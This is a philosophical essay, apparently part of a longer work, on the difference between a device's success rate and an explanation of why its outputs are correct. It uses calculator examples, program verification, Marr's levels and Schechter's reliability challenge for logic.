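A success rate alone doesn't show that a device is responsible for its success. A calculator stuck on the price of a box of sweets is perfectly reliable in a shop where every sale is one such box, but only because the shop sells nothing else. To credit the calculator, we would need to know whether its answer would change if the question did, and more sales of the same box can't show that.

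Even where the device deserves the credit for its right answers, knowing this does not tell us why it gets them right. The device could be adding repeatedly, multiplying by the schoolbook method or looking up each product in a stored table, and these methods succeed for different reasons. Looking up products works only if whoever filled in the table got them right, whereas repeated addition does not depend on a stored list of products.

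### Changing one thing to change another

The philosopher James Woodward has a theory of explanation that is kinder to generalisations. On his view, a generalisation can explain without describing any mechanism, provided it shows how one thing would change if someone intervened on another. The stock example is the ideal gas law,

*pV* = *nRT*,

which relates the pressure *p*, volume *V* and temperature *T* of an amount *n* of gas, with *R* a constant. Siegel and Craver imagine that Anna heats a balloon with a hair dryer until it pops. Warming a gas from 20 °C to 80 °C, or from 293 to 353 on the absolute scale, makes it expand by about a fifth if the pressure stays the same. So the law and the hair dryer together explain why the balloon popped, and the law also allows an estimate of how much less it would have swelled on a lower setting.

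By the same test, some generalisations about reliability do explain something. Suppose a calculator is right whenever the answer fits on its eight-digit display. Yesterday's bill was right, but today's is wrong because the total had nine digits. The generalisation explains the difference between the two days and suggests a remedy, splitting the bill in two. Premise 2 is therefore false for generalisations of this kind, because anyone who states one says something about what a right answer depends on. The premise remains true of a bare rate, such as "right 99 times in 100", which gives the shopkeeper nothing to adjust.

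Woodward and Michael Rescorla, a philosopher of psychology, complained that people who explain things by mechanisms must absurdly deny that the gas law explains anything. Siegel and Craver reply that it depends on what needs explaining. The gas law helps explain why Anna's balloon popped, and they accept Woodward's account of why it does. But if someone asks why gases expand when heated, citing the law only restates the question in symbols. The answer has to describe what happens inside the gas.

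Siegel and Craver treat one of Rescorla's examples in the same way. Some psychologists describe vision as a calculation that uses Bayes' rule to combine the light reaching the eye with prior expectations. This case resembles the calculator's because Bayes' rule is also a standard for how people ought to revise their beliefs. Siegel and Craver accept that such a model can help to explain why John sees a green circle, but it does not explain why his visual system follows Bayes' rule, even roughly.

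The same is true of the generalisation that the calculator is right when the answer fits. The shopkeeper can use it to explain why one bill went wrong and another didn't. But the customer who asked about 408 wanted to know why the generalisation itself is true.

### One statement for many answers

Another defence starts from the idea that we explain facts by bringing many of them under a few principles. Michael Friedman argued in 1974 that science gives us understanding by reducing the number of separate facts we have to accept without explanation. Philip Kitcher developed a related theory, on which, as Páez puts it, explaining means giving a unified account of different phenomena. A single statement about a calculator does cover a great many sums.

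But it covers them as a total covers the items on a bill, and Hempel and Oppenheim had already seen why that isn't enough. Kepler's laws of planetary orbits follow logically from a longer law, made by joining them with an "and" to Boyle's law about gases. The longer law covers more, but deriving Kepler's laws from it would only be explaining them by themselves. Hempel and Oppenheim admitted that they had no solution, and Páez thinks the situation is no better today.

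Friedman's main example was the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. It explains how gases respond to pressure, how fast they diffuse and how much heat they absorb, which had looked like unrelated facts. The success rate only collects facts of one kind, namely that particular answers were right. The explanation by repeated addition does rather better by Friedman's measure, because it connects the right answers with the time the machine takes, the 384 that comes from a faulty counter, and the trouble with 24 × 1.7. So anyone who thinks that explanations work by unifying facts should prefer repeated addition to the success rate.

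### What understanding why adds

None of the four objections shows that a bare success rate explains why an answer is right, but it is still fair to ask what someone gains by having the explanation. The philosopher Alison Hills has given one of the more detailed answers. She holds that understanding why something is so requires both a true belief about the reason and a grasp of how the reason and the fact are related, and that this grasp consists of abilities.

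She lists six abilities. In the calculator example, someone who understands why 408 is right can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in their own words. They can conclude from the fact that the machine adds 24 seventeen times that the answer will be right, and they can supply that reason when told that 408 is right. They can also reason in both directions in similar cases.

Similar cases demand the most of an explanation. Suppose a third calculator, also built to add repeatedly, shows 348 for 24 × 17. A counter that stopped early can't be the only fault, because 348 is not a multiple of 24. The answer is exactly 60 too low. Adding 4 seventeen times gives 68, so six tens should carry from the units column to the tens column, and if the adder lost those carries, the total would be 60 too low. Someone who has worked this out can also predict that the same machine will show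 200 for 24 × 10 and will still get 20 × 17 right. The shopkeeper can find out that 348 is wrong by doing the sum on paper, but can't work out the fault from the wrong answer.

Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, also treats understanding as an ability that comes in degrees. People understand something better the more of its behaviour they can control, the more circumstances they can anticipate and the more questions they can answer about it. A person who understands a device well enough can repair it or even build a new one. For Ylikoski, as for Woodward, the most important questions are about what would have happened if things had been different.

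A success rate does let someone answer a few of these questions.

| Question | From a success rate of at least 99% | From knowing that the machine adds repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| How many of the next 1,000 ordinary sums will be wrong? | About 10 at most, on average | No answer without knowing how often the parts fail |
| What if the shop had bought a calculator that is right 95% of the time? | At least five times as many errors, on average | No answer |
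| What if the machine had not cleared a 5 left over from the last sum? | No answer | It would show 413 for 24 × 17 |
| What if the adder lost every carry from the units column? | No answer | It would show 348 |

The rate does not help us understand the effect of a change inside the machine. The right-hand column also has gaps, because someone can understand exactly why the machine multiplies correctly when it works without knowing how often it breaks down.

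Being able to repeat the right sentence is not enough for understanding either. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises facts from a textbook and seems to understand very little. A shopkeeper who had memorised "it works by repeated addition" could repeat it to the customer and still be unable to apply it to 348. Some philosophers think that the abilities Hills describes amount to no more than really knowing a correct explanation. That dispute doesn't affect the case of the shopkeeper with only a test record, who doesn't know any explanation.

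### Whether the dissatisfaction is only a feeling

A sceptic can still object that people who want more than a success rate just want the pleasant feeling of having understood. Explanations often do come with that feeling, and J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that it is a poor guide. According to Ylikoski, Trout bases his argument on a general human tendency to be overconfident, and so suggests giving up the notion of understanding altogether. Ylikoski replies that Trout cites no studies of how people judge explanations, and that critics have challenged the idea of a general overconfidence bias on theoretical and methodological grounds.

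Twelve studies that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002 provide better evidence that the feeling misleads people. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their basic design. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, then tried to answer a question that only someone who understood the mechanism could answer correctly, and then read an expert's explanation. They rated their understanding again along the way.

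The ratings dropped sharply. Ylikoski reports that participants were often shocked by how little they knew. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. People were much better at judging their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, film plots, and procedures such as cooking pasta, so the illusion is not just general overconfidence. Mills and Keil (2004) tested 48 children in each of three school grades and found that the illusion was already present for mechanical devices in the second and fourth grades.

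In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) report three experiments in which trying to explain one thing led people to claim less knowledge of others. They were testing the usual interpretation, that people who try to explain a zipper discover the gaps in what they know about zippers. In the first experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. Their ratings fell for the device they had tried to explain and for the other five. People sometimes give lower ratings the second time anyway, so the other two experiments included a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything.

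The feeling of *not* understanding is therefore a doubtful guide too, since a failure with zippers can apparently shake someone's confidence about how snow forms. The sceptic is right that feelings settle very little, but the case for wanting an explanation doesn't have to rest on them. Getting from 348 to the lost carries is an ability, and an observer can check whether someone has it without asking how they feel. Rozenblit and Keil's procedure also depends on this distinction between understanding and feeling that one understands, because the feeling can be an illusion only if understanding is something other than the feeling.

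The experiments also suggest that a success rate may not leave people feeling dissatisfied. Rozenblit and Keil proposed that people may confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points to a similar confusion in ordinary English. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a speaker wants to know what to press, not how short-range radio works. A shopkeeper whose calculator has always worked knows what it does and how to use it, and could easily mistake this for knowing why its answers are right. This is a guess, because the experiments did not vary how reliable a device was. If it is correct, the people with the best test records may be the least likely to notice that they lack an explanation.

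A true explanation can produce the same illusion about the next level down. Keil suspected that when people suddenly see what a part of a device is for, they assume they also understand how that part works. Someone who has just learned that the calculator multiplies by adding may think they fully understand it until a customer asks how it adds.

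## What counts as a normative explanation of correctness

"It works by repeated addition" is short for a longer explanation. It omits the fact that someone wants the product of the two numbers, how the lights on the display represent a number, and why adding 24 seventeen times should give the product. One has to spell these out to tell whether a device has an explanation of this kind.

### Three uses of "normative"

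In "normative explanation", the norm is the standard that a correct output must meet. Writers on AI also use the word in two other ways, and the three senses are easy to confuse.

Some standards apply to explanations themselves. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli lists three that guide explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI decisions intelligible. An explanation should be complete, faithful to how the system computes its result, and understandable to the person affected. An explanation, such as the engineer's trace of the miscounting calculator, could meet all three standards without indicating whether the output is right.

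Others want a moral justification for using a system. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses a program that predicts when a patient will die, loosely based on one that Stanford researchers built for palliative care. Telling patients how the program made its prediction, or proving that its predictions are accurate, would not settle whether a hospital should give patients such predictions at all. Moral justification is therefore a separate question from correctness.

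### The five parts

The full explanation of why the calculator multiplies correctly has five parts:

1. A *specification*, which states the standard of correctness explicitly. For any two whole numbers *a* and *b*, the output must be *a* × *b*.
2. An *interpretation*, which says what the machine's states stand for. These lit segments stand for 408, and the pattern of charges in this register stands for the running total.
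3. A *procedure*. Start the total and the count at zero. As long as the count is not *b*, add *a* to the total and 1 to the count. Then display the total.
4. A *demonstration* that anything that follows the procedure meets the specification.
5. An *empirical premise*, that this device carries out the procedure.

A definition becomes a specification when somebody takes it to govern a program. *Computational Intention* (Turner, 2020) uses the example of the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. By itself, this definition only describes a relation between three numbers. When it serves as a specification, the program is at fault if it outputs any other number.

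The interpretation is easy to overlook because a calculator shows ordinary digits. Inside, the calculator might store 408 in binary, as 110011000. But Marr notes that pocket calculators mostly work directly in decimals. A common way to do this uses four binary digits for each decimal digit, and under that encoding the same pattern means 198. Programs need an interpretation too, since, as Turner argues, without some account of what a programming language's expressions mean, nobody could say what it is for a program to meet its specification.

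Engineers usually start with a procedure and build a device to follow it. Nobody writes down a procedure for a trained neural network, so this part of the explanation is much harder to supply.

### Proving that repeated addition multiplies

The demonstration rests on one statement: after *i* steps, the running total is 24 × *i*.

The total equals 24 × *i* at the start, when both are 0. If this is true after some number of steps, it is still true after one more, because 24 × *i* + 24 = 24 × (*i* + 1). So it is true after every step. The count goes up by one each time, so the machine stops after 17 steps, when the total is 24 × 17. The argument doesn't depend on the numbers 24 and 17, so it works for any two whole numbers.

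In computer science, an *invariant* is a statement that stays true throughout a repeated process. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, credits Alan Turing and John von Neumann with each proving a small program correct by a method based on invariants. Robert Floyd introduced the method in general form in 1967.

The proof has to show both that the machine stops and that the total is right when it does. Turner's correctness condition for a program that finds greatest common divisors requires only that any output be the greatest common divisor, so a program that ran forever without output would satisfy it. The machine stops for 24 × 17 because its count is bound to reach 17, but for 24 × 1.7 the count goes from 1 to 2 without ever being 1.7, so the machine keeps adding.

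It is hard to understand the procedure for repeated addition without also understanding why it works, but this is easier to do with Turner's program, which uses Euclid's algorithm. To find the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18, the program divides 48 by 18 and gets a remainder of 12. It then divides 18 by 12, which leaves 6, and 12 by 6, which leaves no remainder. The answer is the last number it divided by, 6.

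A reader can check each of these divisions without learning why 6 is the answer. The reason is that 12 is 48 minus two 18s, so any number that divides both 48 and 18 also divides 12, and any number that divides both 18 and 12 also divides 48. Each step therefore replaces a pair of numbers with a smaller pair that has the same common divisors, including the greatest. The remainders keep shrinking, so the program must stop.

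### When the register runs out

Suppose the calculator keeps its running total in a 16-bit register, which can hold whole numbers from 0 to 65,535. If an addition takes the total past 65,535, the register loses the part that doesn't fit, which amounts to subtracting 65,536. When someone types 300 × 300, the calculator shows 24,464 instead of 90,000.

The proof shows where this goes wrong, because it relies on the assumption that adding 300 to the register increases the total by 300. After 218 steps the total is correct at 65,400. The next addition should make it 65,700, but the register then holds 164, and from then on the total is 65,536 too low.

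The running total never decreases. So if the final product is at most 65,535, every earlier total also fits in the register, and the answer is right. If the product is larger, the register cannot hold it, and the answer is wrong. The machine's operating limits are therefore exactly the pairs of numbers whose product is at most 65,535. It correctly shows 65,535 for 255 × 257, but shows 0 for 256 × 256.

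A shopkeeper who does sums in pence could safely use this machine for any bill up to £655.35. The 300 test sums would probably not have revealed that limit, because few shops have bills that large. More tests could have narrowed it down, but they could not have explained why it is £655.35. The proof explains both the limit and the correct results below it, because the step that makes small products correct fails for large ones.

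Under another specification, 24,464 is the right answer. The C programming language defines arithmetic on unsigned whole numbers to wrap around in this way, and some programs depend on it. A proof for that specification would not need to limit the size of the product, because the running total is always right except for the multiples of 65,536 that the register has dropped.

### Where the standard comes from

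If a change of specification can turn a wrong answer into a right one, it matters who chooses the specification and why. Turner distinguishes two uses of the same definition. If you found Euclid's program on a scrap of paper, written in a language you didn't know, you might run it on a few pairs of numbers and guess that it finds greatest common divisors. The definition of a greatest common divisor would then be your *theory* of the program. If the program later gave some other number, you would revise the theory and leave the program alone. A programmer who uses the definition as a specification would repair the program instead.

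The two people can have the same definition and the same outputs. Someone who found the 16-bit calculator in a drawer might conclude from the output 24,464 that it does not quite multiply, but a shopkeeper who had bought it as a multiplier would return it as faulty.

A specification must stay fixed while someone checks a device against it. If we changed it every time the device departed from it, the device could never be wrong, and proving it right would be worthless. A specification that permits any output has the same defect, because every device trivially meets it.

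A specification can start out as a theory. Turner describes software developers who interview clients, form a theory of what the clients want and revise it until everyone agrees. The developers then adopt the theory as the specification, and from then on a program that disagrees with it counts as incorrect. In a phrase Turner takes from Wittgenstein, the theory has "hardened into a rule". If the developers misunderstood the clients, their program can meet the specification and still be of no use to them.

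Marr's theory of vision deals with this last problem. He held that one has to understand an information-processing device at three levels. The top level, the *computational theory*, covers what the device computes and why. The second covers the representation and the algorithm, such as writing prices in decimal digits and carrying from one column to the next. The third is the hardware. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as a cash register built from wires and transistors. Marr also mentions a museum piece made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays tic-tac-toe using a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

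Marr's levels match the five parts fairly well. *What* the cash register computes, addition, is the specification. Marr's middle level contains the interpretation and the procedure, and the empirical premise describes the hardware. But Marr's *why*, the argument from what shoppers consider fair, is a reason for choosing this specification over another, and it is not one of the five parts. Without it, someone could give a valid proof that a cash register correctly multiplies the prices together, even though shoppers would not accept the total.

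Readers of Marr often overlook his question of why a system computes what it does. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel complain that some treat the computational theory as a mere description of the task, while the philosopher Frances Egan treats it as purely mathematical. They reply with Marr's account of the retina, in which the retina filters the image and the filter's output crosses zero where brightness changes most steeply. This states precisely what the retina computes, but Marr wrote of these zero points, "We have no right to call these edges", unless we can justify doing so.

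The missing reason is a fact about the world, namely that steep changes in brightness tend to occur at the boundaries of objects. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* gives the general form of such a reason, which is that the relations between the representing cells must be similar to the mathematical relations between the things they represent.

For vision, the demonstration depends on an assumption about the world that could be false, whereas 17 × 24 is 408 whatever the world is like. A shadow on a smooth wall, for example, can produce a steep change in brightness where no object ends. Marr looked for assumptions that are generally true of the world, and some of a visual system's limits are the situations where those assumptions fail.

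### Programs that justify their advice

Medicine depends on assumptions of this sort too. Some of the earliest work on getting programs to justify their recommendations involved the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis for individual patients. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* reports that the program already performed very well, so it did not lack reliability.

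When Swartout (1981) wrote *Producing Explanations and Justifications of Expert Consulting Programs*, programs mostly generated explanations by translating their code, or a record of the steps they had taken, into English. Swartout pointed out that these translations can show a user what a program did but not why it was reasonable. Somebody had to write that justification in advance.

Suppose the program lowers the digitalis dose for a patient with too much calcium in the blood. A translation of the code would read, "If calcium is high, reduce the dose." A doctor would want to know that high calcium and digitalis can both disturb the heart's rhythm, and that a patient who already has one risk should get less of a drug that adds to it.

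Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, described a system that could supply such reasons. It had a *domain model*, which contained facts about the field, and *domain principles*, which prescribed what to do. An automatic programmer used both to refine abstract goals step by step into the advice program. XPLAIN recorded this process, so it could justify a line of the finished code by tracing it back to the facts and principles behind it.

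The record justifies the advice program roughly as the proof justifies the calculator, but medical principles, unlike theorems, can be mistaken. If a principle is mistaken, the advice may harm the patient even if XPLAIN can show that the code follows from that principle.

### Reasons for an answer and reasons behind it

Philosophers distinguish *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, from *normative* reasons, which count in favour of acting. In an example by Babic and colleagues, John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because he knows the blood service will test it and tell him the result. This motivating reason explains his donation but doesn't justify it, because his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

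Babic and colleagues compare justifying an AI decision to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, and does not try to find out what actually motivated the trial judge. Babic and colleagues argue that we should likewise look for normative reasons for the decisions of opaque AI systems, since we cannot access the motivating ones.

This may be good advice about decisions, but normative reasons alone do not explain why a system gets things right. The fact that 24 × 17 is 408 is an excellent reason for a calculator to display 408, and it is just as good a reason when the display is stuck on 408. A proof of the multiplication would justify the stuck calculator's answer without explaining anything about the machine.

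The stuck calculator lacks a connection between the reason and the output. Babic and colleagues quote a remark by the philosophers Derek Parfit and John Broome that when we act for a normative reason, "it becomes our motivating reason". Calculators have no motives, but the empirical premise, that the procedure in the proof is the one that put 408 on the display, plays a similar part. XPLAIN had this connection by design, since it justified the code by citing the process that had produced it.

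Even appeal courts do not completely ignore the connection. Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would matter on appeal. A bribed judge may reach the right verdict and give sound reasons for it, but that would be no reason to expect the next bribed verdict to be right.

### A lookup table

A calculator could also store the products of all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. To multiply 24 by 17, it would find the row for 24 and the column for 17 and display the entry.

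Demonstrating that the table meets the specification means showing that every entry is the product of its row and column. That takes 8,100 small proofs, or 4,095 if pairs such as 24 × 17 and 17 × 24 share a proof. Together these proofs are a valid demonstration, so the table has a normative explanation under the five-part account.

That verdict seems right, but the explanation is poor. You learn nothing about 24 × 18 from knowing why the entry for 24 × 17 is right. You can predict that a misprint would make one answer wrong and that the machine will fail on three-digit numbers, but not much else. A customer who asks why the table is right probably wants to know how somebody filled it in, which is a question about its history.

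Real devices often combine a table with a procedure. In 1994 users of Intel's Pentium chip discovered that it got certain divisions slightly wrong. The method of division was sound, but a few entries were missing from a table it used. A proof of the method alone would not have exposed the fault, because it would have assumed that the table was correct.

### Two errors that cancel

Suppose another calculator has two faults. Its total starts at 24 instead of 0, because the circuit that should clear the register copies in the first number. Its count starts at 1 instead of 0, so the calculator stops one addition early. It adds 24 to the starting total sixteen times and shows 408.

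An engineer who compared this machine with its design would list two errors. But the machine gets every product right as long as the second number is at least 1 and the answer fits. This isn't luck, because the two errors together only skip the first step. When the machine multiplies 24 by 17, the total is always 24 times the count, as in the sound machine, and the machine stops when the count is 17.

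So the machine has a normative explanation, but it is based on the procedure the machine follows, not the one in the design. Anyone who explained its answers by citing the design would be wrong about the machine, even though the design is good and the answers are correct. The true explanation also leads to different predictions. On 24 × 0, this machine will keep adding because its count has already passed zero. For 24 × 17, it would show 432 if only the count were fixed and 384 if only the total were fixed.

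A second machine also starts its count at 1, but it starts its total at whatever the last sum left behind. If someone types 12 × 3 and gets 24, then types 24 × 17, the machine starts from 24, adds 24 sixteen times, and shows 408. For this one sum, the two machines go through the same totals. But no one can demonstrate that the second machine's method is correct, because its starting total does not depend on the numbers in the new sum. The next sum will start from 408 and will almost certainly be wrong.

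### Copying a reliable source

A third device sends each multiplication problem to a good calculator in another building and displays the reply, doing no arithmetic itself. One can prove that, as long as the connection works, the device shows whatever the other calculator shows. To prove that it shows the correct product, one also needs the premise that the other calculator is right.

If all anyone knows about the distant calculator is its test record, the explanation accounts for why the copy agrees with the original but not for why either is right. It becomes a full normative explanation only when someone also explains why the original multiplies correctly. The neural network that learned to match human credit assessors' scores is in a similar position.

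Copying a source is sometimes enough to explain why a system is correct, because the source decides what is correct. A bank's screen shows the right official exchange rate because it copies the central bank, and the official rate is whatever the central bank announces. The central bank can't be wrong about what the official rate is, though perhaps it can be wrong about whether that rate is wise. Multiplication is different, because 24 × 17 is 408 even if a trusted calculator displays 409.

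### Do causes explain everything?

A critic could object that all this is unnecessary, because the standard of correctness has no physical effect. Currents in the adder and the counter make the display show 408. Anyone can check that 24 × 17 is 408, and on this view nothing else needs explaining.

But the critic's two facts, that the machine displayed 408 and that 408 is the product, are also true of the stuck calculator. They show that the answer is right but don't rule out coincidence. The proof rules it out by showing that a machine that follows this procedure will, within its limits, give the correct product for whatever numbers someone types.

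The critic also needs a way to describe errors, and as with the miscounting calculator, a causal trace does not provide one. Saul Kripke made this point about machines in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). When wires melt or gears slip, we say that the machine has malfunctioned. Kripke argued that whether it has depends on the program its designer intended, not on the machine alone, since a designer with unusual purposes might have meant to exploit the slipping gears.

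Engineers rely on this sort of judgement when they decide what to repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports the view that a program is a specification for the machine that runs it. A machine malfunctions if it departs from its program, whereas a program has a bug if it departs from its own specification. For example, a calculator might wrongly show 384 because its counter slipped or because the programmer told it to stop one addition early. Replacing a part would fix the first fault but not the second.

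A designer's intentions are also among the causes of the machine, as the critic might reply, but whether an output fits an intention is not a causal question. Kripke also raised a deeper doubt about intentions themselves. He imagined a function, "quus", that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. He then asked what makes it true that someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 meant plus and not quus.

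The 16-bit calculator is a real case of two functions that agree on small numbers. Its circuit does not determine whether it is a multiplier that fails above 65,535 or a device that correctly computes a different function. Philosophers still disagree about what, if anything, answers Kripke's question about people. A normative explanation of the calculator does not need to settle that question, because the shopkeeper and the customer already agree on what the product of two numbers is, but it must take their agreement for granted.

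### Can a proof cover a physical device?

The other objection is that a proof cannot guarantee how a machine will behave. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that one can prove things about an algorithm, because it is a logical structure, but not about a program, which is a causal model of that structure. He concluded that using proof as a completely reliable guarantee of how programs will perform is "not even a theoretical possibility". In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), Paulson summarises the objection as a charge of category error, the mixing of two kinds of knowledge.

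In a letter titled *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other computer scientists called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, since researchers had carefully described the limits of their proofs and did not promise an absolute guarantee. They added that people had applied formal methods to operating systems and hardware as well as to abstract programs.

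Fetzer answered that computer hardware is a physical thing whose properties nobody can learn without experience. He distinguished *absolute* verification, which is conclusive but cannot apply to causal systems, from *relative* verification, which can apply to them but is not conclusive. He also denied having called proofs useless. He objected to pursuing them in the false belief that they guarantee performance.

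By this point the two sides were closer than their tone suggests, since both accepted that a proof about a procedure does not by itself establish how a physical machine will behave. In *Program and Code*, Hähnle suggests calling the mathematical object a "program" and what runs on a machine "code". Turner likewise separates a mathematical notion of correctness from an empirical one. Running Euclid's program on a computer tests the operating system and the hardware along with the program, and however much of this someone proves correct, there will still be some physical part that we can check only by experience.

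Fetzer's argument therefore counts against claims of a guarantee, but not against the five-part explanation, which includes an empirical premise for this reason. An explanation also doesn't need to be certain. If the calculator does add 24 seventeen times, that is why its answer is right, regardless of how confident anyone is that it does. Astronomers likewise use geometry to explain eclipses, although no theorem guarantees that the moon will be where they expect.

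Paulson says that someone has to address every assumption a proof leaves open, though not necessarily with another proof. His example is a proof that a security system is sound, which typically assumes that nobody can break the encryption.

The obvious assumption to examine in the calculator is that the adder adds correctly. Testing it on every possible input would be slow, since there are about 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers. But a simple adder is a chain of 16 small units, each of which adds two binary digits and a carry from its neighbour. Each unit has only eight possible inputs, so 128 checks cover all 16 units. A proof much like the one for multiplication then shows that units which pass, if wired together correctly, will add any two 16-bit numbers whose sum fits. This also explains how the calculator adds, which the customer wanted to know. The checks cannot show that a unit will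 still work on a hot afternoon or in ten years, so the shopkeeper has to keep testing for that.

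## Explaining how a reliable system works and how it came to be reliable

A customer who has followed the proof for repeated addition and the checks on the adder knows why the calculator multiplies correctly. They could still ask how the shop came to have a calculator that works, since most ways of wiring an adder to a counter would produce something useless. The shop has one because engineers set out to build a multiplier and the factory threw away the ones that failed inspection. That explanation doesn't cover people, who also reason reliably, at least about simple things, though no engineer designed them.

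### How mathematicians come to be right

Most of what mathematicians believe about numbers appears to be true. According to *Platonism*, numbers exist outside space and time, do not depend on what anyone thinks and cannot cause anything. Paul Benacerraf argued in "Mathematical Truth" (1973) that if numbers are like this, it is hard to see how anyone could know about them. People know there is a tree outside because light from the tree reaches their eyes, but nothing travels from the number 17 to a mathematician. Clarke-Doane's *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* quotes Benacerraf's demand for something to "bridge the chasm" between the truths and the knower.

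Hartry Field later restated the problem as one about reliability. He wants an explanation of why mathematicians' beliefs largely match the facts. Baras (2016), in *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, uses coins to show why a match can need explaining. Any particular sequence of 100 heads and tails has a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, but an unremarkable sequence is no puzzle, because the coin had to land in some sequence. Two coins have the same chance of matching on all 100 flips, but if they did, anyone would suspect a connection between them.

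Platonists believe in a match of this kind but seem to rule out every connection that could produce it, since they hold that numbers neither cause our beliefs about them nor are created by those beliefs. Field concludes that we have strong reason to reject at least one of the Platonists' claims. This argument is called the *Benacerraf-Field challenge*.

Schechter (2010), in *The Reliability Challenge and the Epistemology of Logic*, raises the same challenge for logic, where the puzzle can't be attributed to strange objects. People are right about such truths as "every walrus is a walrus", and he thinks this needs explaining too. On his view, the puzzle arises because logic is objective, meaning that its truths do not depend on us and that only a few of the ways people might have reasoned are correct. If logical truths did depend on us, our being right about them would be no more puzzling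 than Arthur Conan Doyle's being right about Sherlock Holmes. There would also be no puzzle if every way of reasoning were correct, because people would then have been right however they reasoned.

### From beliefs to the mechanism

Schechter makes the challenge more precise in two steps. People who believe the logical truth "if both A and B, then either B or C" can usually reach it by supposing both A and B, inferring B, and then inferring either B or C. Their belief is true because each inference leads from truths to truths. So the challenge is to explain the reliability of the mechanism that makes these inferences, which also works on premises that have nothing to do with logic.

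He then divides the question about the mechanism into two. The *operational question* asks how it works such that it is reliable. The *etiological question* asks how it is that we have a reliable one. (Doctors call the study of the causes of a disease its etiology.)

The two answers can be quite different, as they are for vision. Light bounces off objects and stimulates the eye, and the brain turns this stimulation into a representation of what is there. These physical and psychological facts imply that visual beliefs are mostly true in surroundings like ours, which answers the operational question. The etiological answer is that our ancestors who saw their surroundings correctly survived and reproduced more often, and they passed the ability on.

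Neither question is quite the same as asking how a mechanism works or where it came from. An engineer can explain how the calculator with the short counter works and which factory made it, even though that calculator isn't reliable.

We can also have a good explanation of how a machine works and a poor one of how it came to be reliable, or the reverse. We can explain well how the calculator with two cancelling faults works, but it came to be reliable by luck. A shopkeeper who knows only that a careful manufacturer designed and tested a calculator can say roughly how a reliable machine came to be on the counter, but not how it multiplies.

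### Rules that lead from truths to truths

Schechter thinks the operational question is easy to answer for deduction. People reason by rules such as "from both *p* and *q*, infer *q*", and these rules necessarily preserve truth, so they can never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. He says people don't need contact with a realm of logical facts to reason reliably in this way.

This is a normative explanation of the same kind as the one for the calculator. The standard of correctness is that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The rules are the procedure, and the demonstration shows that each rule meets the standard. As with the calculator, the explanation also includes an empirical premise, here that people follow these rules.

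That premise is less secure than Schechter's brief answer suggests. Some psychologists think people reason by picturing situations rather than by applying rules, and people make many mistakes. In the Wason selection test, most people choose the wrong cards when asked which ones would test a rule. Schechter's *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?* treats such errors as mostly slips in applying good rules. If that is right, his explanation covers the rules people have, but not how often they apply them properly.

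The etiological question is harder because nothing guaranteed that people would end up with good rules. Schechter argues that we can't answer it just by finding out what caused people to use the rules they do and adding that those rules preserve truth. In his example, the number of New York subway passengers was prime on every day in March, and someone can explain why each person did or didn't travel on each day. These explanations entail that the totals were prime, but it is still a mystery why they always were. Similarly, a history of our rules that never mentions their reliability would leave it looking like an accident.

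He considers three ways to do better. One is a faculty of rational insight, by which people "see" that an inference is good. This doesn't solve the problem, because we would then have to explain how we came to have reliable insight.

Another proposal is that the rules are part of what logical words mean, so that anyone who understands "and" must reason with it correctly. But not every set of rules gives a word a sensible meaning. The philosopher Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk", with the rules "from *p*, infer *p* tonk *q*" and "from *p* tonk *q*, infer *q*". Anyone who followed these rules could infer any statement from any other. So the proposal doesn't explain why people ended up with words like "and" instead of "tonk".

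Schechter thinks evolution is the most promising explanation of how we came to reason reliably. An animal that knows a predator is in one of two groves, and learns that it isn't in the first, is safer if it concludes that the predator is in the second. Natural selection would have acted on such reasoning only in matters like food and danger, but he suggests that rules that work for every subject arose as a by-product of an efficient mechanism for reasoning about those few. He is less hopeful about mathematics, because evolution might favour consistent theories but a consistent theory can be false, and he is least hopeful about morality.

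An evolutionary explanation has to say what ancestors were selected *for*. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Natural selection increased the number of animals with both features, but only the pumping helped them survive. Field objects that nobody can similarly distinguish accepting the correct logic, whatever it is, from accepting the particular logic we have. We would have to work out what would have been selected if the correct logic were very different, and we don't know how to reason about that. Schechter (2018), in *Is There a Reliability Challenge for Logic?*, replies that several logics would have been accurate, powerful and simple enough to be useful. If any of them could have evolved, evolution seems to have selected for what they have in common.

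### A classroom full of readers

Even a good evolutionary explanation leaves something out. In *The Nature of Selection* (1984), the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober imagines a classroom that admits only children who can read. The admission rule explains why everyone in the room can read, but not why any particular child can, which depends on what that child's parents and teachers did. If the school had admitted everyone, the same children would still be able to read, but some of their classmates would not.

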